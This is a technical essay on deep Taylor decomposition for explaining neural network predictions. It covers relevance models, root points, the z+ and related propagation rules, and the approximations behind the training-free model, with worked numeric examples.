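# Relevance models in deep Taylor decomposition: treating upper-layer relevance as a linear function of activations

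## Explaining a prediction one layer at a time

Deep Taylor decomposition explains one output of a trained neural network in terms of its input. It is a kind of feature attribution, which means it gives each input feature a number for how much that feature contributed to the output. When the input is an image, the features are pixels, and the numbers, shown as colours over the picture, form a heatmap. Montavon, Bach and colleagues proposed the method in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which *Pattern Recognition* published in 2017.

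The method works backward from the output, splitting the output score among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then each neuron's share among the neurons one layer down, and so on until it reaches the pixels. Each split is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slopes at one point. For most layers of a deep network, however, nobody can write the function to be expanded in a usable form. Montavon and colleagues replaced it with a simpler function, which they called a relevance model. Much of the later criticism of the method concerns this replacement.

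### Relevance, conservation and positivity

Attribution is easy for a linear model. If the score is $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the natural contribution of feature $i$ is its term, $w_i x_i$. With weights 2 and −1, inputs 3 and 1, and no bias, the score is 5, and the features contribute 6 and −1.

This differs from measuring how sensitive the score is to each feature. The sensitivities here are 2 and −1 for every input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity shows what would make an image more or less of a car, while a decomposition of the score is meant to show what makes it a car.

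The networks at issue here consist of layers of ReLU neurons (short for rectified linear unit). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations below it, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$a_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

$a$ is an activation, $w$ a weight and $b$ a bias. The letters $i, j, k, l$ index neurons in successive layers from the input upward, so neuron $j$ is one layer below neuron $k$. We write $x_i$ for the input.

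The relevance of a neuron or an input feature, written $R$, is the share of the output score that the method assigns to it. The score is usually that of a single class, before the network converts its scores to probabilities. Montavon and colleagues required conservation, which means that the shares add up to the score, $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$, and positivity, which means that $R_i \ge 0$ for every feature. They called a heatmap with both properties consistent. When the score is zero, a consistent heatmap must be blank, because non-negative numbers that add up to zero are all zero.

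Positivity is more debatable than conservation, because it assumes that no part of the image counts against the class. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later book chapter by Samek, Arras and colleagues from the same group, keeps conservation, but only approximately, to leave room for biases. It also calls for relevance that can be positive or negative, so that trees could count as evidence against an urban scene.

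Both properties constrain only loosely where the relevance should go. A heatmap is consistent whether it spreads the score evenly over all the pixels or gives the whole score to the first one. Montavon and colleagues pointed this out and concluded that the rest of the specification has to come from the choice of a particular algorithm, for which they used the Taylor expansion.

### One expansion for the whole network

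Take a reference input $\tilde{x}$ and expand $f$ around it:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x=\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon$$

The term $\varepsilon$ contains all second- and higher-order terms. If we choose $\tilde{x}$ so that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the first term is zero, and we can take each term of the sum as the relevance $R_i$ of one feature. Such a reference input is called a root point. For a detector of buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred away. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ would then be nonzero only at the building's pixels, so only they could receive relevance.

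The method ignores the higher-order terms, $\varepsilon$, because most of them involve several features at once and are hard to divide among those features. Conservation therefore depends on $\varepsilon$ being small.

The choice of root also matters a great deal. Samek and colleagues mention the function $f(x, y) = xy$. At the root $(0, 0)$ both slopes are zero, so neither variable gets any relevance and the entire score is left in $\varepsilon$. Expanding at the root where $x$ keeps its actual value and $y$ is zero gives the whole score to $y$. Setting only $x$ to zero gives the whole score to $x$. All three expansions are legitimate for the same function and data point.

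Expanding the whole network once requires a suitable root, which can be hard to find. Montavon and colleagues considered the natural candidate, the root nearest the input $x$. Finding it means minimising $\|\tilde{x} - x\|^2$ subject to $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$ over all admissible images. This generally takes an iterative search that evaluates the network repeatedly, and the search may fail because the problem need not be convex.

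A successful search can still return a useless root. Very small, carefully chosen changes to an image can drastically alter a network's output, as adversarial examples show. The nearest root may therefore look the same as the original image, in which case the difference between the two explains nothing a person could recognise.

A further problem is that the gradients of a deep ReLU network can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, even where the output barely changes. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten digit step by step across the input of a convolutional network and tracked how much relevance fell in each quarter of the image. The relevances from a single Taylor expansion varied strongly, although the output varied relatively little.

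### Linear regions

Much of this trouble comes from the geometry of ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means its input space divides into regions, and within each region the same neurons are active and the output is a linear function of the input. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) define the linear region of an input as all the points that have the same gradient as the input and can be reached from it without passing through a point with a different gradient.

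A first-order expansion is exact within one linear region, so $\varepsilon$ is zero there. If the root point lies outside the input's region, its slopes may be largely unrelated to those at the input, and there is no bound on the error.

Expanding a whole network at once can lose part of the score, even with one input. Let $f(x) = \max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x - 1)$ and take $x = 2$, where the score is 4. There is only one feature, so a conservative explanation must give it a relevance of 4. The slope is 1 between 0 and 1, and 3 above $x = 1$. If we expand at a point just above zero, where the score is practically zero, the slope is 1 and the distance is 2, so the feature receives 2 and the other half of the score is left in the residual $\varepsilon$. Using the slope at the data point instead would give 6, which is too much. We can't fix this by choosing a root in the region above $x = 1$, because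 the score there is never below 1.

Real networks have far more regions than this. Sixt and Landgraf note that in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and they suspect that the regions' small size is the more general problem behind the reasons the method's inventors gave. A valid root point for the expansion has to lie very close to the input, and there may be no root that close.

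The one exception is a ReLU network without biases, where scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. Shrinking the image towards zero therefore keeps it in the same linear region, and the score vanishes in the limit, which always provides a root. The expansion there is exact and gives $R_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, known as gradient times input, which satisfies conservation. The nearest root can be too close to the image to be informative, but Samek and colleagues object that this root is an almost blank image, usually too far from the actual one, and they blame the distance for spurious negative scores. The gradients are also as noisy as before.

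The losses also appeared in practice. Montavon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on pairs of handwritten digits, with a target output of 100 if the pair included a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. They then found the nearest image whose score was under a tenth of the original and expanded the score there. The heatmaps were mostly positive, but a large fraction of the score never reached the pixels. The score left at the root can account for at most a tenth of the original, so the rest of the missing score must be in the remainder $\varepsilon$. On a network with two such layers, the heatmaps were noisy as well as incomplete. For CaffeNet and GoogleNet, large image classifiers of the time, searching for roots took too much computation to be practical.

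These tests used small networks, and the people who ran them were proposing an alternative. Still, the geometry gives an independent reason to expect the same result, and worse results in deeper networks.

### The recursion

The alternative was to try explaining each step of the network separately and then combine the explanations, since a deep network is a chain of simple steps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that Bach and colleagues published in 2015, already worked in roughly this way. It passes relevance backward through the network by a fixed rule at each layer. Bach and colleagues designed the rules to conserve relevance, but many rules do this, and the choice among them was largely heuristic. Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to derive such rules.

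The recursion starts at the top, where the relevance of the output neuron is the score itself. Suppose now that we already have the relevance $R_k$ of every neuron in some layer. For each $k$, treat $R_k$ as a function of the activations $a_j$ in the layer below, and find a root point $\tilde{a}^{(k)}$, a set of lower activations at which $R_k$ would be zero. The first-order term for neuron $j$ is the share that passes from $k$ to $j$. Neuron $j$ usually feeds many upper neurons, so we add up what it receives from all of them:

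$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{a=\tilde{a}^{(k)}} \big(a_j - \tilde{a}^{(k)}_j\big)$$

Then we do the same thing one layer down, with the new $R_j$ in the role of $R_k$. The superscript on the root point indicates that each upper neuron has a root of its own. If every one of these small expansions is exact, no relevance goes missing at any neuron, and the totals agree from layer to layer:

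$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_i R_i$$

Montavon and colleagues compare the conservation of relevance to electric current, which neither builds up nor disappears at the nodes of a circuit. Positivity also holds for the whole explanation if it holds at each step.

The hope was that these local functions would be much better behaved than the whole network. A single ReLU neuron has only two linear pieces, one active and one inactive, and its roots lie along a boundary that is easy to find from the weights. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2016), the short version of the paper, describes the strategy, which is to treat Taylor expansion as the correct explanation of a single neuron and depart from it as little as possible while adding constraints and layers.

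Sixt and Landgraf find this motivation vague. They observe that nobody has produced axioms for deep Taylor decomposition like the four that uniquely determine Shapley values, a method of sharing credit. That seems right, so the case for the recursion depends on whether its steps are sound.

### The function that the recursion needs

Each step of the recursion begins by treating $R_k$ as a function of the activations in the layer below, called the relevance function. We know this function at the top of the network because the relevance of the output neuron $l$ is its activation, and the definition of a ReLU neuron gives that activation in terms of the $a_k$.

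One layer down it is already less simple. On the active side of the output neuron the slope with respect to $a_k$ is the weight $w_{kl}$, so the first step of the recursion gives

$$R_k = w_{kl}\,\big(a_k - \tilde{a}^{(l)}_k\big)$$

If the root point were fixed, $R_k$ would be a rescaled and shifted ReLU neuron, which would be easy to expand in the next step. In general, though, the root moves with the data. Its position can depend on all the activations in the layer of $k$, and through them on all those in the layer below. A lower neuron with no connection to $k$ can therefore change $R_k$ by changing the other neurons that share the same relevance with $k$. With another layer on top, $R_k$ becomes a sum of such terms, each with its own moving root and an upper relevance that has the same kind of structure.

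Montavon and colleagues wrote only that, far below the output, the function mapping a layer's activations to the relevance $R_k$ may be unknown although it may still exist. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) lists its existence among the assumptions of the method. Samek and colleagues show that the function does exist for an ordinary feedforward network. Given the activations of one layer, we can compute the forward pass up to the output and then the redistribution back down. Both are deterministic, so those activations determine $R_k$.

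By the same argument, the function is awkward because it contains the rest of the network twice, once in the forward pass to the output and once in the backward pass that propagates relevance down.

Sixt and Landgraf write out the exact recursion and remark that an automatic differentiation library could implement all of it except the choice of root points. That choice takes the most computation, because the exact method needs a root of the nested relevance function for every neuron in every hidden layer. The single expansion was unattractive for the same reason, since it also required searching for a root of a complicated function.

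As Montavon and colleagues define it, a relevance model predicts an upper neuron's relevance from the activations in a layer below, in a form that lets us divide the predicted amount among those activations. They proposed a training-free model, which reuses the network's own weights and treats the higher layers' contribution as a constant, and a min-max model, which is a small extra network fitted to the relevance scores. Both have the same form as a network with a single layer of ReLU neurons, for which the relevance function is known and the root points can be found with simple algebra.

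## The one-layer network, where the relevance function is known

Montavon and colleagues worked through the one-layer case before turning to deep networks. They called their example a detection-pooling network, because the hidden neurons detect features of the input and the output neuron pools them by adding up their activations:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big), \qquad a_k = \sum_j a_j$$

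We write the inputs as $a_i$ rather than $x_i$ because the same formulas will later apply to hidden-layer activations. Every bias $b_j$ is zero or negative, for a reason related to finding root points.

### Relevance at the hidden layer

The relevance of the output neuron is its activation, so $R_k = \sum_j a_j$. To pass it down one layer we need a root point, a set of hidden activations $\tilde{a}_j$ whose sum is zero. Many sets of numbers add up to zero, but hidden activations come out of a ReLU and can't be negative, so the only admissible root has every $\tilde{a}_j$ equal to zero. The slope of the sum with respect to each $a_j$ is 1, which makes the first-order term for neuron $j$ simply $a_j - 0$:

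$$R_j = a_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

A sum is linear, so the Taylor residual in this step is zero. The relevances therefore add up to the output, and none of them is negative.

The root stays at zero for every input, unlike in a deeper network. $R_j$ therefore depends on the inputs only through neuron $j$'s own weighted sum, and we know the relevance function exactly for every input.

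### Finding a root along a search direction

Next, we expand each $R_j$ in terms of the inputs, using a separate root point for each hidden neuron. If $R_j = 0$, the data point is already a root and the neuron passes no relevance to the inputs. If $R_j > 0$, we look for a root on the plane $\sum_i \tilde{a}_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0$, which separates the inputs that activate the neuron from those that don't.

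A plane contains infinitely many points, so we have to choose one. Montavon and colleagues pick a search direction $v$, which may differ from neuron to neuron, and move along it from the data point until they reach the plane. With $\tilde{a}_i = a_i + t v_i$, the condition for being on the plane becomes

$$\underbrace{\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j}_{R_j} + t \sum_i v_i w_{ij} = 0$$

This gives $t = -R_j / \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$, and the distance travelled in coordinate $i$ is

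$$a_i - \tilde{a}_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

The slope of $R_j$ with respect to input $i$ is $w_{ij}$. Multiplying slope by distance and adding up over the hidden neurons gives the general rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

For each hidden neuron the fractions sum to one, so the rule conserves relevance for any direction that reaches the plane. Sixt and Landgraf note that only directions perpendicular to the weight vector fail to reach it. Positivity requires a stricter condition, and a direction guarantees it if each $v_i$ is either zero or has the same sign as $w_{ij}$.

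A ReLU neuron has no derivative on the plane, since the slope is $w_{ij}$ on one side and zero on the other, so the derivation uses the slope from the active side. In their 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues put the root just inside the active side, where the output is nearly zero. The data point and the root then lie in the same linear region of $R_j$, and the expansion is exact. Expanding at any other point on the active side would also be exact, but it would leave an amount of relevance equal to the neuron's output at that point unassigned. The derivation goes all the way to the plane to avoid this remainder.

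We can now correct the result for the earlier example, $f(x) = \max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x - 1)$ at $x = 2$, where a single expansion gave 2 or 6 instead of 4. If we write the second term as $\max(0, 2x - 2)$, this is a detection-pooling network with biases 0 and −2, and each hidden neuron has a relevance of 2. The first neuron has its root at 0 and a slope of 1, so it passes down $1 \times 2 = 2$. The second has its root at 1 and a slope of 2, so it passes down $2 \times 1 = 2$, which brings the total to 4. No single reference input could give this result, because the two neurons switch on at different points.

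### The z+ rule

Montavon and colleagues based the remaining choice, the direction, on the values the inputs can take. The most important case is a layer whose inputs are ReLU activations and therefore never negative.

The shortest path to the plane follows the weight vector, but it can lead outside this domain. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and 1, bias −1, and inputs 3 and 0 has its nearest root at $(1, -1)$, but a ReLU layer cannot output −1. We could search for the nearest root without negative coordinates, but this would require solving an optimisation problem for every neuron.

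Montavon and colleagues settled for a line segment that is sure to contain a root. It starts at the data point and ends at the point where every input with a positive weight is zero and every other input keeps its value. No point on the segment has a negative coordinate. At the far end, the weighted sum plus the bias is

$$\sum_i a_i w_{ij}^- + b_j \le 0, \qquad w_{ij}^- = \min(0, w_{ij})$$

so the neuron is inactive there. It was active at the start, and the sum changes continuously in between, so it must pass through zero on the way. This argument needs the bias condition, since a positive bias could keep the neuron active along the whole segment.

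The direction is the difference between the two ends, which means that $v_i = a_i$ where the weight is positive and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. Writing $w_{ij}^+ = \max(0, w_{ij})$, we get $v_i w_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}^+$, and the general rule becomes

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j$$

This is the z+ rule, also called LRP-alpha1-beta0, which Bach and colleagues had already found heuristically. All its terms are non-negative. Its denominator is zero only when no input contributes positively to the neuron's sum. If the bias is non-positive, such a neuron is inactive and has no relevance to redistribute. The explanation of a detection-pooling network with non-negative inputs is therefore always consistent.

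### A neuron worked by hand

For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1, bias −1, and inputs 3 and 1, its activation, and hence its relevance, is $6 - 1 - 1 = 4$.

The z+ direction is $(3, 0)$, so we lower the first input and leave the second at 1. The neuron reaches zero when $2\tilde{a}_1 - 1 - 1 = 0$, which puts the root at $(1, 1)$. The first input moves by 2 and has a slope of 2, so it receives a relevance of 4. The second input does not move, so it receives 0. The total is 4, as conservation requires.

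The first input contributes 6 to the weighted sum, but the z+ rule assigns it a relevance of only 4. The second input and the bias both lower the neuron's activation, and the rule reflects this by reducing the first input's relevance instead of assigning negative relevance elsewhere.

Other domains and directions give sibling rules:

- The w-squared rule assumes that inputs can be any real numbers and searches along the weights, $v_i = w_{ij}$, which leads to the nearest root and to shares in proportion to $w_{ij}^2$.
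- The plain z rule, or LRP-0, searches along the line to the origin, $v_i = a_i$, and gives shares in proportion to $a_i w_{ij}$; its segment stays inside all the domains considered here, but its shares can be negative.
- The box-constrained rule is for pixels that lie between a lowest value $l_i \le 0$ and a highest value $h_i \ge 0$, and it searches towards the point where pixels with positive weights are at their lowest and pixels with negative weights at their highest, giving shares in proportion to $a_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$.

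Applied to the same neuron, with both inputs limited to the range from 0 to 3 for the box-constrained rule, they give these results:

| Rule | Root point | Relevance of input 1 | Relevance of input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z+ | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| w-squared | (1.4, 1.8) | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| plain z | (0.6, 0.2) | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| box-constrained | (1.5, 2) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

All four expansions are exact and conserve relevance, yet even the sign of the second input's relevance differs between them. The plain z rule gives it −0.8 because this input lowers the neuron's activation. The w-squared and box-constrained expansions give it positive relevance because the second input is higher at their roots than its actual value of 1, and moving from the root down to that value helps the neuron fire.

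Exactness therefore doesn't determine which rule to use. The input domain doesn't either, because it may contain many roots, as Sixt and Landgraf point out. In this example, all four roots would be admissible even if inputs were restricted to the box from 0 to 3. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to choose.

I think the decomposition rule is not unique, although the choice is not entirely free. If we require positive relevance and a root inside the domain for every possible data point, the plain z rule fails the first requirement, and the w-squared rule fails the second whenever inputs can't be negative. The w-squared rule also splits a neuron's relevance in the same proportions whatever the input, so only the factor $R_j$ makes the explanation specific to one data point. Montavon and colleagues compare the rule to older measures of variable importance based on the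 absolute size of the weights. In the example with weights 2 and 1 and inputs 3 and 0, the second input receives a relevance of 1 although its value is zero.

### Biases and the origin

A positive bias can leave a neuron without a root. With weights 2 and 1, a bias of 1 and non-negative inputs, the activation is always at least 1, so the relevance is not zero at any admissible point.

Ordinary trained networks do have positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance, by adding $\max(0, b_j)$ to the denominator of the rule. Because the bias then receives some of the relevance, the relevance of the pixels adds up to less than the score. In their 2017 tutorial, they recommend the more direct approach of forcing the biases to be zero or negative during training. They expected this also to make the activations sparser, and so to help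 disentangle the relevance at each layer.

Negative biases need no separate treatment, because $R_j$ already includes them and the rule divides what remains among the inputs. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) treats the redistribution of the bias and the choice of root point as separate design choices. In the one-layer network, the search direction determines both the root point and how the bias is redistributed.

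Montavon and colleagues originally justified the bias condition slightly differently. They wrote that non-positive biases guarantee a root of the whole network at the origin, and that this makes the standard Taylor decomposition applicable. Sixt and Landgraf give a counterexample in which every bias is −1. At the origin every neuron's sum is then −1, so every neuron is inactive and both the output and the gradient are zero. A Taylor expansion there would give each input a relevance of zero and leave the entire score in the residual. Any input with a positive score lies in a different linear region, so the origin is not a usable root.

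The neuron worked by hand has the same problem. Both of its slopes are zero at the origin. If we used the active-side slopes of 2 and −1 anyway, with the origin as the reference point, the inputs would receive 6 and −1. These add up to 5 instead of 4, an error equal to the size of the bias.

The counterexample is correct, but it weakens the reason given for the bias condition more than it weakens the propagation rules. None of the rules expands at the origin when the biases are negative. The plain z rule uses the origin only as a point where the neuron is certain to be inactive, so the segment from the data point must cross the plane before it reaches the origin. In the example it crosses at $(0.6, 0.2)$, and the slopes on the active side of that point are correct. The counterexample does rule out expanding the whole network at the origin in a single step, which works only in the limit for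 networks without biases.

### The form that relevance models copy

Relevance models use the formula for $R_j$, which is a single ReLU neuron with fixed weights and a zero or negative bias. This function is linear where the neuron is active, so its expansion there is exact, and the search-direction formula gives the shares without computing the root explicitly. Reusing this in a deep network requires an argument that an upper neuron's relevance, as a function of the activations below it, has roughly the same form.

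*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) extends the approach beyond neural networks in the usual sense to models such as support vector machines, which classify an input by comparing it with stored examples called support vectors. The relevance to be passed down is a product of three terms, each a complicated nonlinear function of the input. The relevance model treats two of them as locally constant and replaces the third with a linear function of the input. A Taylor expansion then divides the result among the features, with the reference point on a chosen segment, much as in the one-layer network. The approximation is especially accurate when one pair of support vectors strongly dominates the rest.

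The Taylor expansion of a piecewise linear relevance model is exact within its linear piece, but its usefulness as an explanation depends on how closely the model matches the true relevance function. In the one-layer network, the model and the true relevance function are the same.

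## The training-free relevance model

A large network may take weeks or months to train, and Montavon and colleagues thought it should be possible to explain one without also fitting a relevance model for each neuron. Their training-free model uses the network's own weights and biases and adds only one constant per neuron, which stands for the influence of the higher layers.

### Three factors

The 2015 derivation concerns a network that alternates between detection layers and pooling layers. The detection neurons $j$ are the same as in the one-layer network. A pooling neuron $k$ combines a group of detection neurons, its pool, by taking a norm of their activations:

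$$a_k = \|\{a_j\}\|_p = \Big(\sum_j a_j^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the norm is a sum, as in the one-layer network. As $p$ grows, the norm approaches the largest activation in the pool, which is the output of max-pooling. The pooled activations then feed another detection layer, whose neurons have the index $l$.

Suppose that we already know the relevances $R_l$ and have used the z+ rule to pass them down to the pooling neurons:

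$$R_k = \sum_l \frac{a_k w_{kl}^+}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'l}^+} R_l$$

The activation $a_k$ appears in every term of the outer sum, so we can take it out. We then multiply and divide by the sum of the activations in the pool, which is the same as their $L^1$ norm because none of them is negative:

$$R_k = \Big(\sum_j a_j\Big) \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\|\{a_j\}\|_p}{\|\{a_j\}\|_1}}_{\rho_k} \cdot \underbrace{\sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+ R_l}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}}_{d_k}$$

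This is still an identity. The sum $\sum_j a_j$ is the relevance function of the one-layer network. The pooling ratio $\rho_k$ corrects for the difference between the actual pooling operation and a plain sum. The top-down term $d_k$ contains everything that comes from the higher layers, and it is large when neuron $k$ has strong positive weights to relevant neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to wheels should have a larger top-down term when we explain the score for "motorcycle" than for "cat", even if its activation is the same.

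The approximation is to treat $\rho_k$ and $d_k$ as constants, although both depend on the detection activations. $R_k$ then becomes a fixed multiple of $\sum_j a_j$. With the root at zero, as before, each detection neuron receives $R_j = \rho_k d_k a_j$. Since $\rho_k d_k$ equals $R_k / \sum_{j'} a_{j'}$, we can write this as

$$R_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}} R_k$$

$R_j$ is now a constant times a ReLU neuron whose inputs are the activations $a_i$ one layer down. We can redistribute it with any of the rules from the one-layer network. If we choose the z+ rule again, the resulting $R_i$ has the same form as the $R_k$ at the start, so we can repeat the argument one layer lower.

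### The arguments for treating them as constant

Montavon and colleagues give little support for this step. They observe that the pooling ratio stays the same when neurons in the pool swap activations, or when all the activations grow by the same factor. They also say that relevance in the higher layers mainly determines the top-down term. From this they conclude that the ratio and the top-down term depend only weakly on the detection activations.

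For a pool with activations 3 and 1 and $p = 2$, the pooling ratio is $\sqrt{10}/4$, or about 0.79. Swapping the activations or doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged, but raising only the smaller one from 1 to 2 lowers it to 0.72.

Montavon and colleagues address such changes in the *Pattern Recognition* version. They argue that in a sufficiently large pool, independent variations of the activations look like swaps between neurons, which leave the norms unchanged. This argument is plausible for a pool of hundreds of neurons whose activations fluctuate around a stable distribution, but less convincing for a small pool. It also doesn't quite fit the Taylor expansion, whose slopes describe what happens when one activation changes and the others stay fixed.

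The preprint's remark about the top-down term is a weak argument, because the higher relevances themselves depend on the activations below. The journal version argues more specifically that $a_k$ influences $d_k$ most directly through the denominator of $d_k$, where it is one term in a sum over many neurons, so the effect should be very limited. This argument does not cover the relevances $R_l$, which also appear in $d_k$ and change with $a_k$ through the forward pass.

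Montavon and colleagues also acknowledge the difficulty more openly in the journal version. Early on, they warn that the relevance function may depend on the relevances of higher neurons as well as on the activations below, but they assume for the moment that a decomposition in terms of those activations alone is possible. The propagation rules are the same in both versions.

### What a constant pooling ratio does to the shares

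Treating the pooling ratio as constant changes how relevance is divided among the detection neurons, but not the total. We can see this by keeping $d_k$ fixed and expanding the norm itself. Scaling all the activations in the pool towards zero scales the norm by the same factor, so the expansion becomes exact as the expansion point approaches zero along this path. Each detection neuron then receives a share proportional to $a_j^p$.

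For activations 3 and 1 and $p = 2$, these shares are 90% and 10%, whereas the constant pooling ratio gives 75% and 25%. The difference is larger for max-pooling, because expanding the maximum gives all the relevance to the stronger neuron, while the constant ratio still gives it 75%.

Bach and colleagues used this winner-take-all rule for max-pooling in their original version of LRP. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend proportional shares instead, because these make the explanation continuous. If two activations are almost equal, winner-take-all moves all the relevance from one neuron to the other when their order flips, whereas the proportional shares hardly change. Continuity is a good practical reason to use proportional shares, but it has no bearing on whether the pooling ratio is constant.

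Sum-pooling and average-pooling avoid the problem because the ratio is exactly 1 for sum-pooling and one divided by the pool size for average-pooling. The tutorial therefore recommends them over max-pooling when training a network that is meant to be explained this way.

### One activation times one constant

The tutorial also has a shorter derivation, which works without a separate pooling layer. Here $k$ is a ReLU neuron that receives the activations $a_j$ directly, with a bias $b_k$ that is zero or negative. Montavon and colleagues assume that its relevance is a product,

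$$R_k = a_k c_k$$

where $c_k$ is positive and constant. This $c_k$ is the modulation term. It corresponds to the top-down term $d_k$ of the earlier derivation. The pooling ratio is no longer necessary, since a sum-pooling neuron is just a ReLU neuron with weights of 1 and no bias.

A positive factor can move inside the maximum, so the assumption turns the relevance into a ReLU neuron of its own:

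$$R_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j \, w_{jk} c_k + b_k c_k\Big)$$

The tutorial's name for this is a relevance neuron. It has weights $w_{jk} c_k$ and bias $b_k c_k$, and it switches on at exactly the same activations as the original neuron. We can therefore search for its root along the z+ segment. The share that passes from $k$ to $j$ is

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j \, w_{jk}^+ c_k}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} \, w_{j'k}^+ c_k} R_k = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+} R_k$$

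To repeat this one layer down, we need $R_j$ to be an activation times a positive constant as well. Adding up the shares from all upper neurons, taking out $a_j$ and replacing $R_k$ by $a_k c_k$ gives $R_j = a_j c_j$ with

$$c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+ \, a_k \, c_k}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}$$

The recursion starts at the output neuron, where the relevance equals the activation and the modulation term is exactly 1. In the layers below, the z+ rule guarantees the product form and a nonnegative modulation term $c_j$. However, $c_j$ may not be constant, because it depends on $a_j$, which appears in the denominator and affects the numerator through $a_k = \max(0, \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k} + b_k)$.

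Montavon and colleagues argue that this dependence is very indirect, "diluted by two nested sums". The inner sum runs over all the neurons in $j$'s layer, so $a_j$ is only one of many contributions. The outer sum runs over the neurons in the layer above, so each fraction is also only one of many. The rest of the formula consists of weights, biases and the layer above's modulation terms $c_k$, which are approximately constant by the previous step. They conclude that $c_j$ is approximately constant too, so we can build a relevance neuron for $j$ and go on to the next layer.

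The argument makes it plausible that a single activation in a wide layer has little effect on its own modulation term. It does not bound that effect, or the error that accumulates when each layer relies on the approximation in the layer above. It also applies only to changing one activation at a time, whereas moving to a root in the layer below usually changes many of the $a_j$ together.

### An example and the four-step computation

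The tutorial contains a small network that computes the larger of two non-negative numbers:

$$f = \max\Big(0,\ \tfrac12 \max(0, a_1 - a_2) + \tfrac12 \max(0, a_2 - a_1) + \tfrac12 \max(0, a_1 + a_2)\Big)$$

For inputs 3 and 1, the three hidden neurons have activations 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3. The output neuron has no bias and a weight of one half from each hidden neuron, so $R_k = \tfrac12 a_k$. The modulation terms of the hidden neurons are therefore all one half, and in this case they are exactly constant. The first relevance neuron, for example, is $\max(0, \tfrac12 a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2)$.

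Montavon and colleagues split the z+ rule into four elementary steps, which are convenient to program. Applied to the hidden relevances 1, 0 and 2, they give:

| Step | Values in the example |
|---|---|
| $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}^+$ | 3, 1, 4 |
| $s_k = R_k / z_k$ | 1/3, 0, 1/2 |
| $c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}^+ s_k$ | 5/6, 1/2 |
| $R_j = a_j c_j$ | 5/2, 1/2 |

The larger input receives 2.5 and the smaller one 0.5, which add up to the output of 3. If both inputs are 2, each receives 1. The tutorial uses this network to show that the explanation changes smoothly when the smaller input becomes the larger one, while gradient times input jumps from one input to the other.

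In a convolutional layer, the first and third steps can use the software's existing routines for activations and gradients. We only need a copy of the layer with its negative weights and all its biases set to zero. The whole explanation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which made the training-free model practical for CaffeNet and GoogleNet.

The example has too few neurons for any dilution. If the first input rises from 3 to 6, its modulation term rises from 5/6 to 11/12. This change doesn't matter here because propagation stops at the inputs. If there were another layer below, the next step would treat 5/6 as constant.

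### The constant cancels

The modulation term $c_k$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the share $R_{j \leftarrow k}$, so it cancels. Passing relevance down from neuron $k$ therefore requires its relevance, its weights and the activations below it, but not $c_k$. The pooling ratio and the top-down term cancel in the 2015 rule in the same way.

In the four-step program, $c_j$ is the value of the modulation term at the actual activations. The program multiplies it by $a_j$ to get $R_j$ and doesn't use it again. It never computes the term at a second point to check whether it changes.

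Conservation and positivity do not require $c_k$ to be constant. Any neuron $k$ with some excitatory input passes down exactly $R_k$ in non-negative shares, however $R_k$ was computed. A heatmap from the training-free model can therefore be consistent even if the modulation terms $c_k$ vary widely.

Conservation is weak evidence that the training-free model is accurate, because the rule can conserve all the relevance even when the approximation behind it fails completely. Take the neuron from the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1, bias −1, inputs 3 and 1, and activation 4. Suppose its true relevance function were $a_k^2$, which is 16 at these inputs. The modulation term is then $a_k$ itself, so it is not constant. The training-free model fixes it at its current value of 4 and passes the entire 16 to the first input. But the true relevance function is flat at its root, so a first-order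 expansion there would pass down nothing and leave all 16 in the residual.

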